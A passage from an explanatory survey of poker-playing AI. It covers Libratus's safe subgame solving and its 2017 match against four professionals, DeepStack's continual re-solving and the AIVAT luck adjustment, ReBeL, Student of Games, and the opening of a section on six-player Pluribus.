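| Exact equilibrium values | 1/4 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |

With estimates, the new strategy is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm bound its exploitability. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames. Suppose each estimate of what the opponent would earn against σ* is off by at most Δ. If the program chooses the strategy whose smallest margin is largest, that strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than σ*.

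With estimates this accurate, σ* has no margin below −Δ, so the chosen strategy has none either. The opponent therefore earns at most Δ more than the estimate with any hand, and the estimate is at most Δ above the true value.

The method relies on an abstraction giving good estimates of values even when it gives a poor strategy. Brown and Sandholm tested this in a two-round form of hold'em small enough to solve. In perfect play, the second player wins about 37 mbb/game. An abstraction with 0.02% of the full game's size produced a poor strategy for the first player, which a perfect opponent could beat by 112 mbb/game. But its estimate of the second player's winnings in perfect play was 35 mbb/game, close to the true value.

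The estimates are still unlikely to be exact, and a solver that treats them as exact can make odd choices. Suppose the estimates for two of the opponent's hands are 1 and 10. One strategy holds these hands to 0.99 and 9.99, while another holds them to 1.01 and 0. The safe methods choose the first because the second lets one hand exceed its estimate by 0.01. Brown and Sandholm instead treat each alternative payoff as a random amount centred on the estimate, so that a large gain on one hand can outweigh a tiny excess on another.

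### The blueprint and the subgame solver

Libratus applies these ideas to a blueprint that it computes with counterfactual regret minimization. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the abstraction reduces no-limit hold'em from 10^161 decision points to 10^12. The abstraction includes more bet sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, because the program can choose its own bets but has to round the opponent's.

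In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually plays from the blueprint, which distinguishes every hand in those rounds and includes many bet sizes. Solving a subgame that early would require grouping hands again and would probably not give a better strategy. From the third round on, Libratus solves subgames during play and uses the blueprint only to estimate the value of each of the opponent's hands. It can start solving earlier if no further bets or raises are possible.

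The solver deals the opponent every possible hand, works out which hands Libratus might hold given its earlier play, and runs CFR+ on the augmented subgame. It treats all hands separately but still considers only a selection of bet sizes. This limit matters because the 2Δ theorem assumes that the solver finds the strategy that maximizes the smallest margin. Brown and Sandholm note that using no abstraction in the subgame would ensure this.

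Libratus uses unsafe solving once in a hand, when it first reaches the third round, because unsafe solving needs less precomputed information and performs well in some situations. It uses safe solving each time it re-solves later in the hand.

When the opponent makes a bet that is not on the list, Libratus starts a new subgame immediately after it. For each hand the opponent might hold, the alternative payoff is the most the opponent could have earned with that hand through a listed action. The solver then looks for a response that leaves the opponent no better off for having chosen an unlisted bet. Its solution becomes the blueprint for the rest of the hand, and the procedure, called nested subgame solving, starts again at the next bet. DeepStack's developers independently arrived at a similar method at about the same time.

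Unsafe solving is harder to fit into this scheme. It needs the probability that the opponent would make the bet with each hand, and the blueprint has no such probabilities for a bet it doesn't include. So the program has to go back one move and solve a larger subgame that also includes the alternatives to the bet.

Because Libratus chooses its own bet sizes during play, it can also vary them. At the start of subgame solving in each hand, it increases or decreases all of them by a random percentage between 0 and 8. Its opponents therefore faced slightly different bets from hand to hand and had to keep adjusting.

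### Overnight repairs

The blueprint's rounding errors remain in the early rounds, and the third module, the self-improver, reduces them between playing sessions. After each day of the match, it selected three bet sizes that the human players had used in the first betting round, based on how often they had used each one and how far it was from the nearest listed size. A supercomputer calculated responses to them overnight, and Libratus added a response to the blueprint if the calculation had come close enough to a solution by morning.

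Poker programs had more often used such data to model opponents and exploit their errors, which leaves a program open to being exploited in return. Libratus copied only the bet sizes and then computed equilibrium-style responses, so its repairs would work against anyone. However, Brown and Sandholm say that it avoided exploitation only "to a first approximation". Libratus usually included a second, default bet size when calculating a response, because the opponent might not always bet the new amount. Leaving out the default was riskier, and Libratus used responses calculated that way only against a player who bet the new amount most of the time.

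Libratus took about 25 million core-hours of computation. Brown and Sandholm put 6 million of these into the blueprint, 3 million into solving subgames and 3 million into self-improvement. The other 13 million went into experiments and evaluation.

### Tests in small games

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability exactly in three smaller poker games with two or three betting rounds. The blueprints grouped hands in the last round, and the program solved a subgame once, when it reached that round. Players had only two bet sizes, both included in the abstraction, so the results show only the effect of removing card abstraction. The figures are in mbb/game.

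| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgame solving | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving with the original guarantee | 54.1 | 23.1 | 252 |
| Safe solving with estimates | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving was the best method in the small game, but in the large game it made the blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A better blueprint did not prevent this. In the large game, exploitability after unsafe solving was 65.6 mbb/game with 200 groups of hands, 38.2 with 2,000 and 397 with 30,000, although the blueprint with 30,000 groups was by far the least exploitable of the three before solving.

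The method in the last row combines estimated values, gifts and random alternative payoffs. It improved on the blueprint by a factor of more than four in every game and was the best of the "safe" methods in these games, although in theory it can be worse than the blueprint. It also beat the original re-solving method, which has a stronger guarantee.

In Brown and Sandholm's test with an unlisted bet size, nested safe solving cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb/game, and nested unsafe solving cut it to 148. Most of the gain therefore came from computing a fresh response, and the safety conditions added a smaller improvement.

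### Against another program

In full no-limit hold'em, Brown and Sandholm played Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8, mbb/game |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without rarely chosen late actions | 18 ± 21 |
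| Nested solving, only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knew | 59 ± 28 |
| Full nested solving | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was no stronger than its predecessor, Baby Tartanian8. Dropping the blueprint's rarest actions in the last two rounds may have helped against a program that never adjusts, but it also makes play more predictable and so more exploitable, and the full Libratus doesn't do it in those rounds. Most of the improvement came from subgame solving. Libratus did nearly as well when it used only bet sizes on Baby Tartanian8's list (third row), which suggests that it didn't win simply by making bets that Baby Tartanian8 had to round to a listed size.

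A win of 63 mbb/game was large for the competition, where Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20. But like the older programs' results against Cepheus, it gives little information about exploitability.

### The match against four professionals

From January 11 to January 30, 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou at a casino in Pittsburgh. All four specialized in two-player no-limit hold'em, and Brown and Sandholm describe them as top-10 players of that game. Les and Kim had been on the team that beat Claudico, Carnegie Mellon's previous program, in 2015. Spice writes in *Upping the Ante* that the 80,000 hands of that match were too few to settle which side was better, so the organizers increased the number by half.

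They also reduced the role of luck by pairing the players. Each player received the cards that Libratus held against their partner. One partner played on the casino floor and the other in a separate room.

The players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes Les as saying, "at least I'm not losing any money." The remaining $120,000 was divided according to how much better each player did against Libratus than the worst performer of the four, so everyone had a reason to play every hand well even once the team had no hope of winning. Helping a teammate could reduce a player's own share, but the four still met each evening to compare notes and plan.

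Libratus led from the start, but after six days the humans were within $50,000. That night they decided to re-raise every hand, using a bet size they expected to trouble the program. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* reports that the plan failed badly, though Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky. By the end of the ninth day, Libratus was ahead by $459,154 after 49,240 hands, a win rate of about 93 mbb/game (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). It won at roughly twice that rate over the remaining hands.

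Chou told Spice and Allen that whenever the team found a weakness, it was gone the next day. The overnight repairs are one explanation for the growing margin, but the humans never played a version of Libratus without them for comparison, and their own play was changing too. McAulay told Aupperlee (2017), in *No bluff*, that fatigue was a factor. The players sometimes spent 12 hours a day at the tables, then studied the day's hands and slept for a couple of hours. They also lacked the software that normally shows them an opponent's statistics while they play online.

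McAulay had the impression that Libratus adapted to individuals and stopped bluffing a player who called every bet. But Brown and Sandholm wrote in a public question session on Reddit that Libratus kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even after the cards had been revealed (No-Limit-AI, 2017, *Science AMA Series*). By agreement, it also ignored how long a player took to decide, while the humans were free to use any such clue about Libratus.

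They attributed much of Libratus's advantage to its bet sizes. People typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, and can manage only one or two sizes in a situation. Libratus could balance about ten, from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot. Very large bets are hard to answer correctly. In the bluffing game from the first section, the right response to a bet of 20 times the pot is to call one time in 21.

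### How certain the result is

Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead. With a big blind of $100, that is 147 mbb/game, for which Brown and Sandholm give a P value of 0.0002. The calculation treats the hands as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, although both sides adapted during the match. They offer the P value mainly as a guide to how much luck the game involves, and consider a margin of this size over 120,000 hands unambiguous regardless.

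The evidence that Libratus beat the team is strong, but the results for individual players are much less certain. Libratus finished ahead of all four, but Kim lost less than $86,000, according to Aupperlee. If Kim played a quarter of the hands, that is under 29 mbb/game. The published P value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/game for the whole match and about 80 for a quarter of it, so Kim's loss could easily have been bad luck.

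Outside researchers could not easily check how Libratus would fare against an opponent who knew its strategy. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for its main components but withheld the program because people play the game for money online. *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) reports that Strategic Machine, a company Sandholm founded, received an exclusive licence to the technology.

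## Value networks over beliefs: DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games

Libratus usually waits until the third betting round to solve subgames, because its solver can't reach the end of the hand from earlier rounds. A chess program can search at any point in the game because it looks only a few moves ahead and uses an estimate of each resulting position's value in place of the rest of the game. DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games brought this kind of search to games with hidden information, which required a new definition of a position.

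### Why a chess-style value fails

Brown and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors to show the difficulty. The winner gains 2 points from the loser if either player throws scissors, and 1 point otherwise. Player 1 chooses first and hides the choice, then player 2 chooses. In equilibrium, both players throw rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every throw earns 0 on average.

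A one-move search for player 1 would try each throw and look up the equilibrium value of the resulting position. All three values are 0, so the search gives no reason to prefer the 40-40-20 mix to always throwing rock, which player 2 could beat every time with paper. The bluffing game in the first section had the same problem because checking and bluffing were both worth 0.

The values leave out how often player 1 makes each throw. Call these probabilities r for rock, p for paper and s for scissors. If player 2 knows them, throwing rock earns player 2 an average of 2s − p, paper earns r − 2s, and scissors earns 2p − 2r. Player 2 will choose the largest, so after player 1 has thrown, the position is worth

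V(r, p, s) = −max(2s − p, r − 2s, 2p − 2r)

to player 1. Always throwing rock gives −1, and throwing each a third of the time gives −1/3. V reaches 0 only at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so a one-move search that maximizes V finds the equilibrium.

In *Student of Games*, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) measured how exploitable a more conventional search can be. They tested a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strong Go programs, that guesses the hidden cards at random before each simulated line of play. They tried 84 combinations of settings in Leduc hold'em, the six-card research game. The least exploitable combination was still exploitable by 0.465 chips per game, nearly half of the one-chip ante.

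### A game of announced probabilities

Brown and colleagues explain the fix with a thought experiment. Two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Now suppose that only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of each action for every possible card, 156 numbers in all. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the card the player actually holds.

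Both players hear the announcement and see the action, so both can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card. In the bluffing game, A might announce "always bet a winning hand, and bet a losing hand half the time". If the referee then bets, both players know the probability that A has a winning hand is ⅔, so calling is worth ⅔ · (−1) + ⅓ · 2 = 0 to B.

The new game is strategically identical to the original if the players know each other's policies, but nobody has private information any more. Its positions, called public belief states, consist of everything both players have seen, plus the probabilities of the private information each player might hold, given the policies in use. In the card game, the state is the betting so far and 104 probabilities. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single equilibrium value, just as every chess position does.

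Each move in this game consists of 156 continuous numbers, so a program could search it like chess only in principle. Brown and colleagues instead use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which requires the expected payoff of each hand. They proved that these payoffs can be calculated from the slope of the value function.

In the coin-guessing subgame from the last section, suppose the coin is heads with probability h. Player 1 averages 1 − 2h dollars if player 2 guesses heads and 2h − 1 if player 2 guesses tails, and player 2 picks whichever is lower. At h = 0.8, player 2 guesses heads, and the position is worth −$0.60 to player 1. The line 1 − 2h passes through this point, and its endpoints give player 1's payoffs when player 2 guesses heads: −$1 if the coin is heads (h = 1) and $1 if it is tails (h = 0).

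### DeepStack: a new solution for every decision

DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, has no blueprint. Whenever it has to act, it solves a subgame from the current situation, takes one action from the solution and discards the rest. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving.

Between decisions, DeepStack keeps two lists. One is its own range, the probability that it holds each hand given how it has played. The other contains the opponent values, an amount the opponent can expect to earn with each hand. The solver uses these values as the alternative payoffs in safe subgame solving. After DeepStack acts, it updates its range by Bayes' rule and takes new opponent values from the solution. When a public card appears, it switches to the values computed for that card and rules out hands that contain it.

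After the opponent acts, DeepStack changes neither list. The opponent could already expect to earn the listed amounts before acting, so allowing the same amounts afterward gives the opponent nothing extra. DeepStack can therefore start the next subgame with the actual pot and never has to round an unexpected bet.

In the first two betting rounds, the solver stops when new public cards appear and uses a neural network to estimate the values from there on. In the last two rounds, it solves to the end of the hand. The hand probabilities at the stopping points change with every iteration of CFR, so the solver queries the network again each time. It considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. This reduces each subgame to about 10^7 decision points, few enough for a single graphics card to solve the subgame in under five seconds.

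Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's error is below ε and the solver runs T iterations, exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. DeepStack leaves out most bet sizes, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. When it acts first in a betting round, it also speeds up solving by mostly assuming that the opponent's hand comes from DeepStack's estimate of the opponent's range, which is unsafe if the estimate is wrong.

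Schmid and colleagues later pointed out that the measure of error in DeepStack's theorem is also too strict. Suppose player 1 wins by matching player 2's hidden coin, and plays heads with probability 0.501. Player 2's only perfect reply is to always play tails, which makes heads worth −1 and tails worth 1 to player 1. At 0.499 the perfect reply flips, and so do the values. A network that gives 0 for both is therefore badly wrong by DeepStack's measure. But 0 is correct for both if player 2 picks heads or tails with equal probability, which is only 0.002 worse for player 2 than the perfect reply. The theorem by Schmid and colleagues counts a network as accurate if its values fit at least one nearly perfect strategy.

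### How DeepStack learned its values

The network takes the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges as input, with hands grouped into 1,000 buckets. It outputs the value of every hand for each player, as a fraction of the pot. It has seven hidden layers of 500 units each. A final step adjusts the outputs so that the two players' total values sum to zero.

The training worked backwards from the end of the game. Moravčík and colleagues generated 10 million random situations just after the fourth public card, solved each to the end with CFR+, and trained a network on the solutions. This took 175 core-years. They then generated a million situations just after the first three public cards, solved those using the first network's values at the stopping points, and trained a second network on the solutions. A third network speeds up decisions before any public cards appear, when the first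 three could be any of 22,100 possible sets.

The ranges in these situations were also random, because CFR passes through many strange ranges before it reaches a solution. On situations held back from training, the first network's average error was 0.026 of the pot and the second's was 0.034, by a measure that gives small errors less weight.

### The match against 33 professionals

Moravčík and colleagues recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks. They played from November 7 to December 12, 2016, a month before Libratus played in Pittsburgh. Only 11 players completed all 3,000 hands. Over all 44,852 hands played, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/game (95% confidence interval). After an adjustment for luck, the figure was 486 ± 40.

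Burch, Schmid and colleagues (*AIVAT*, 2016) developed the adjustment with the inconclusive Claudico match in mind. AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, corrects a player's result after every random event whose probabilities are known.

Suppose DeepStack's estimated winnings are 300 chips if the next card is a heart, which happens a quarter of the time, and 20 chips otherwise. The average is 90. If a heart comes, AIVAT subtracts 210 chips from DeepStack's result, and if not, it adds 70. These corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so bad estimates make AIVAT less precise but do not bias the result towards either side.

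AIVAT makes the same correction for DeepStack's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. It also averages over all the hands DeepStack could have held, weighting each by how likely DeepStack was to get it and play it the same way. This is valid because the opponent couldn't see DeepStack's cards and so would have acted the same against any of those hands. AIVAT cannot remove the luck in the opponent's random choices, because nobody knows the opponent's probabilities.

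AIVAT worked especially well for DeepStack because the program's value network supplied good estimates. It reduced the standard deviation by 85%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes a test with a simpler program, where the reduction was 68%. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the DeepStack match, an evaluation of Pluribus and several Annual Computer Poker Competitions as landmark uses of AIVAT.

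The adjustment matters most for individual players. Martin Sturc, who ranked first among the humans, won 515 ± 575 mbb/game in chips, but after AIVAT's correction for luck his estimated result was a loss of 70 ± 119. His match was the only one of the 11 full matches in which DeepStack's estimated lead was not statistically significant. DeepStack's average lead over the 11 was 394 mbb/game.

Moravčík and colleagues also played DeepStack against local best response, the test player that had beaten every competition program by thousands of mbb/game. Local best response lost by at least 383 mbb/game in all four settings, including one that allowed it 56 bet sizes in the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its network. This rules out the simple weaknesses of the older programs, but a player that looks further ahead might still find other weaknesses.

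### Which program was first?

DeepStack's match ended before Libratus's began, but Brown and Sandholm wrote in their paper on Libratus that "No prior AI has defeated top human players in this game." Carnegie Mellon University likewise said in December 2017 that DeepStack had yet to face top professionals. According to *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players*, Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, conceded that Libratus had faced stronger players but questioned whether people play their best after nearly a month of continuous poker.

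DeepStack's and Libratus's opponents differed in both skill and incentives. DeepStack's players had registered themselves as professionals, and many did not specialize in the two-player game. Only the top three finishers won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so a player who fell far behind had little financial reason to keep playing well, whereas each of Libratus's opponents could earn more by losing less.

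Card Player noted that DeepStack's winning margin was more than three times Libratus's, but said the difference could reflect the opponents and conditions. The four players who did best against DeepStack lost between 70 and 170 mbb/game, similar to Libratus's average win of 147, but counting only its most successful opponents makes DeepStack look weaker than it was.

The two teams also disagreed about evidence from matches between programs. Brown and Sandholm cited Libratus's win over Baby Tartanian8. Moravčík and colleagues relied on local best response instead, because programs that play each other almost evenly can differ greatly in exploitability, as Act1 and Slumbot did. Card Player reported that no match between DeepStack and Libratus was planned. There is strong evidence that DeepStack beat the professionals it played, but this does not establish that it could beat the best specialists.

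### ReBeL: learning values from its own play

Brown and colleagues compare training DeepStack on random situations to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. Most of DeepStack's training situations would never come up in a game. DeepStack compensated for this by grouping hands and using some knowledge of poker to choose its random ranges. ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues built at Facebook, gets its training situations from self-play. Pluribus avoided a value network over beliefs by letting players choose among several prepared strategies at the depth limit.

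A game of self-play begins with the public belief state at the start of the hand and proceeds as follows:

1. ReBeL builds a subgame that extends to the end of the current betting round.
2. It solves the subgame with CFR. In each iteration, it works out the beliefs that the current policies would produce at each stopping point, and the value network estimates what every hand is worth there.
3. It averages the values of the hands at the start of the subgame over all iterations and adds them to the network's training data.
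4. It picks one iteration at random and follows that iteration's policies to a stopping point. To explore, one player makes a random move a quarter of the time.
5. The belief state at the stopping point becomes the start of the next subgame, and the procedure repeats until the hand ends.

ReBeL's value network starts with random values. Subgames in the last betting round don't need the network because the rules determine their payoffs, so ReBeL gets sound training data for them from the beginning. Once the network has learned these values, ReBeL can also solve the subgames just before them accurately, and the improvement spreads back to the start of the hand. A second network learns to suggest a starting policy for each subgame, which reduces the number of iterations needed to solve it.

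Step 4 uses a random iteration because the solver queries the network in every iteration, often with beliefs far from those of the final solution. Training only on the final beliefs would leave the network inaccurate on the beliefs from earlier iterations.

### Safe play from a random iteration

The program can calculate the beliefs exactly in self-play because it knows both policies, but it doesn't know a human opponent's policy. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, suppose ReBeL is player 2 and has calculated that player 1 throws rock with probability 0.4001, paper with 0.3999 and scissors with 0.2. Always throwing paper is a best reply to these probabilities. But an opponent who knows how the program works could then throw scissors every time.

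Libratus and DeepStack limit this danger by giving the opponent alternative payoffs. ReBeL doesn't need them because it runs the same procedure in a match as in training. It picks a random iteration of the solver, acts according to that iteration's policy, and assumes the opponent did too. The next subgame starts from the resulting beliefs.

This is safe because the average of the policies over all iterations approaches equilibrium, and playing a randomly chosen one has the same effect as playing the average. One iteration might always play rock, which does no harm if such iterations come up 40% of the time. The opponent cannot know which iteration was picked, even if they know the algorithm. Since early iterations tend to be poor, ReBeL uses linear CFR and picks later iterations more often.

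### What the convergence theorem covers

Brown and colleagues proved that ReBeL approaches a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. They first replaced the neural network with an ideal memory that stores the latest value for every belief state encountered and returns 0 for all others. With unlimited self-play and T iterations of CFR per subgame, the memory's error is at most C/√T for any belief state that can arise in play, where C depends on the game. They then showed that if the network's error is at most δ, ReBeL's distance from equilibrium has an upper bound that shrinks as δ falls and T grows.

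A real network has no guaranteed limit on its error. The version of ReBeL that played hold'em also used at most nine actions in a situation, and a modified form of CFR that feeds the network beliefs based on the average policy so far. Brown and colleagues have not proved this modification sound, but it helped in practice. The modified version beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4 mbb/game, while an otherwise identical one with the proven algorithm lost by 10 ± 3. The ± values for ReBeL, here and below, are one standard error.

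Brown and colleagues could measure exact exploitability only in smaller games. In a form of hold'em where the betting starts in the third round, ReBeL did about as well as 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. A network trained on uniformly random beliefs, without DeepStack's grouping of hands, learned nothing useful. In Liar's Dice with one six-sided die per player, ReBeL had an exploitability of 0.024, compared with 0.002 for CFR on the whole game with the same number of iterations.

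### ReBeL's results in hold'em

ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/game and local best response by 881 ± 94. It beat Baby Tartanian8 by only 9 ± 4, compared with 63 ± 14 for Libratus, so these results do not show that ReBeL was stronger than Libratus. ReBeL did use far less knowledge of poker than earlier programs, with one value network for all rounds and no grouping of hands.

ReBeL's human opponent was Dong Kim, who had lost less to Libratus than the other three professionals who played it. Kim played 7,500 hands from home, at his own pace and on up to four tables at once, while ReBeL took under two seconds per hand on average. After the AIVAT adjustment, ReBeL won 165 ± 69 mbb/game, which is 2.4 standard errors above zero. The unadjusted result, 358 ± 188, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

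Kim earned a dollar per hand, raised or lowered according to the adjusted score, with a minimum of 75 cents. The pay reached this minimum at a loss of 50 mbb/game, so larger losses did not reduce it further, although Kim did not know the exact score during the match. Brown and colleagues describe ReBeL's play as superhuman, but the evidence from human play is a significant win over one leading specialist, much less than Libratus's 120,000 hands against four specialists.

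Brown and colleagues generated ReBeL's self-play training data on 90 machines with eight graphics processors each. They released the code for Liar's Dice but not for poker, partly because ReBeL can adapt within seconds to any number of chips and any bet size, which would make it useful for cheating.

### Student of Games: one algorithm for four games

Much of the DeepStack team later built Student of Games at Google DeepMind and published it in *Science Advances* in 2023. They wanted a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information. DeepStack and ReBeL search every line of play to a fixed stopping point, which suits poker's short betting rounds, but chess and Go have too many continuations for this. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, instead extends its search tree mainly along promising moves.

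Student of Games combines the two approaches in growing-tree CFR, which alternates between solving the current tree and expanding it. To solve the tree, it runs CFR, with a network supplying values where the tree ends. To expand it, the program draws a possible hidden state from its beliefs and plays a simulated game down the tree. It chooses moves half the time by CFR's average policy and half the time by AlphaZero's rule, which favours moves that look good or that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation leaves the tree, the program adds the new position. It adds all the possible next moves in games with hidden information, where good play may mix several, but only the most promising one in chess and Go.

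Schmid and colleagues proved that if a game takes one initial solution and D further ones, exploitability is at most

(5D + 2) · (Fε + NU√(A/T)).

Here F is the number of positions at the edge of the tree, ε is the network's error, N is the number of information sets inside the tree, U is the largest possible difference in value between two strategies, A is the largest number of moves at any decision, and T is the number of iterations. The bound grows only in proportion to the number of decisions in a game. It holds only if the program never removes positions from the tree during a search.

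The network learns from self-play. Part of its training data comes from belief states that the program evaluated with the network, some of which it saves and later solves with a fresh search. Unlike ReBeL, the program uses safe re-solving with alternative payoffs, so it can search more deeply in a match than in training without losing the guarantee.

In Scotland Yard, unlike in poker, some actions are hidden, so the hidden information changes as the game is played. One player, Mr. X, moves secretly around a map of London while detectives try to catch him within 24 rounds. The detectives see what kind of transport he takes but see his location only in certain rounds. Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot, the best earlier program, using 400 simulations per search to PimBot's 10 million.

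Student of Games was weaker than specialized programs in the other three games. In chess, AlphaZero rated 172 Elo points higher with the same number of simulations, which means it would score about 73% against Student of Games. In Go, the gap was 1,169 points, and Student of Games won only 2 of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero with half as many simulations. Schmid and colleagues suggest that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden. Each iteration of CFR goes through the whole tree, so the running time grows with the square of the number of iterations.

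The table shows the programs' winnings in poker, in mbb/game. Supremus is an improved version of DeepStack by another team.

| Program | Against Slumbot | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against local best response, fold or call only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | – | 63 | – |
| DeepStack | – | – | 428 |
| ReBeL | 45 | 9 | – |
| Supremus | 176 | – | 951 |
| Student of Games | 7 | – | 434 |

Student of Games beat Slumbot by only 7 ± 3 mbb/game over 3.1 million hands. The paper describes the ± 3 as a 95% interval in one place and as one standard error in another, but the lead is statistically significant either way. The margin was probably small partly because the program could use only one bet size in each hand, chosen at random between half the pot and the whole pot.

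### The cost of listing every hand

All three programs need a probability for every private state a player might be in, and their networks return a value for each. In hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible hands, so two players require 2,652 probabilities, which a network of ordinary size can handle. Scotland Yard needs only 200, with 199 for the stations where Mr. X might be and one for the detectives, whose positions everyone can see.

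The network's input grows in proportion to the number of private states. Brown and colleagues call this intractable for games such as Recon Chess, in which the players have very little information in common. In Stratego, a program could not store a list of all the private states. Schmid and colleagues suggest using a generative model to sample likely hidden states instead of listing them all. Brown and colleagues note that, because of their result on slopes, a network could in theory return one number for a whole belief state instead of a value for every private state, but it would still need a compact description of the beliefs as input.

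## Six-player poker: Pluribus

The theoretical guarantees for Libratus, DeepStack and ReBeL hold only in two-player zero-sum games, but the most common format of poker is six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, which plays this format using many of Libratus's methods, without a theoretical guarantee that they would work.

### Equilibria that do not fit together

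If the players in a two-player zero-sum game each compute an equilibrium separately, their strategies will still form an equilibrium together. With three players, this can fail. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, which Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder (2011) describe in *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*.

Three sellers choose among 12 spots around an island, numbered like the hours on a clock. If they choose different spots, each earns the sum of the distances to the next stand in each direction, in dollars. Their earnings always total $24. If they space themselves evenly, each earns $8 and nobody can do better by moving, so every even spacing is an equilibrium.

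Suppose Alice computes the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and sets up at 12. Bob computes the one at 1, 5 and 9 and sets up at 1, while Candy computes the one at 2, 6 and 10 and sets up at 2. Each is playing part of a correct equilibrium, but Bob is between the other two and earns $2, while they earn $11 each. He could have earned $10 anywhere on the long stretch between Candy and Alice. In Brown and Sandholm's version, the sellers can choose any point on the ring, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

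Before holding a competition in this game, Zinkevich and colleagues ran a trial tournament, which a program that never moved won against a variety of sophisticated AI programs.

### Two players against a third

An equilibrium also protects only against players who change strategy one at a time. In the Lemonade Stand Game, two sellers who stand on opposite sides of the island share $18 and leave the third with $6, wherever the third stands. In the 2010 competition, two of the three programs stood opposite each other in 96.7% of rounds, compared with about 23% for random play.

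MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give an example in which joining forces is even more harmful. Players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. Attacking player 0 wins a point from player 0 if player 0 is relaxing, but the attacker can then lose a point to the third player. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other, player 0 relaxes, and everyone earns 0. If only player 1 switches to attacking player 0, player 1 wins a point from player 0 but loses one to player 2. If both switch, they gain a point each and player 0 loses two. Player 0 could have avoided this loss by always defending, without giving up any points, but had no reason to do so in the equilibrium.

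### Equilibria that nobody can compute

Even finding one equilibrium is hard in games with three or more players. No known algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, and Brown and Sandholm note that such an algorithm would have surprising consequences for complexity theory.

The difficulty appears even in three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a four-card deck and there is one round of betting. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports an exact solution in under 2.5 seconds, after removing moves that are never worth making. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) reports that an improved solver needed 1.1 seconds for the full four-card game but could not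 solve the five-card version in eight hours, even though each player has only 20 information sets in that version.

Brown and Sandholm therefore did not aim for an equilibrium. Their goal was a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals.

### A cheap blueprint

Pluribus computed its blueprint through self-play, starting from random moves. It used a sampling version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) with linear weighting in the early iterations. With six players, CFR still drives each player's average regret toward zero and eliminates moves that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do, but its average policy is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

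Pluribus's abstraction was much coarser than Libratus's. It distinguished every hand in the first betting round but used only 200 buckets in each later round, whereas Libratus had 2.5 million in the third. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, calculate that a second-round bucket covers 6,434 different situations on average. In 95% of iterations, the program skipped most moves with very negative regret, which saved time and made the buckets less crude. Good six-player strategies fold most hands early, so with these moves skipped, the program visited those hands less often in later rounds, and they had less influence on the policy of the bucket they shared with other hands.

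The computation took eight days on a 64-core server and needed less than 512 gigabytes of memory. It used 12,400 core-hours, compared with 6 million for Libratus's blueprint. Brown and Sandholm estimated that it would cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time.

### Continuation strategies at the depth limit

Pluribus normally plays from the blueprint only in the first betting round. After that it searches, but it can't always look ahead to the end of the hand as Libratus did, because subgames grow exponentially with the number of players. DeepStack's solution, a network that estimates the value of a position from the players' beliefs, also needs more computation with each extra player.

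Pluribus instead lets the players choose how to play after the point where the search stops. The bluffing game from the first section shows why this helps. Suppose A's search stops just after a bet, and the blueprint has B call half the time. As long as B sticks to the blueprint, A earns the same 0.75 chips however often it bluffs.

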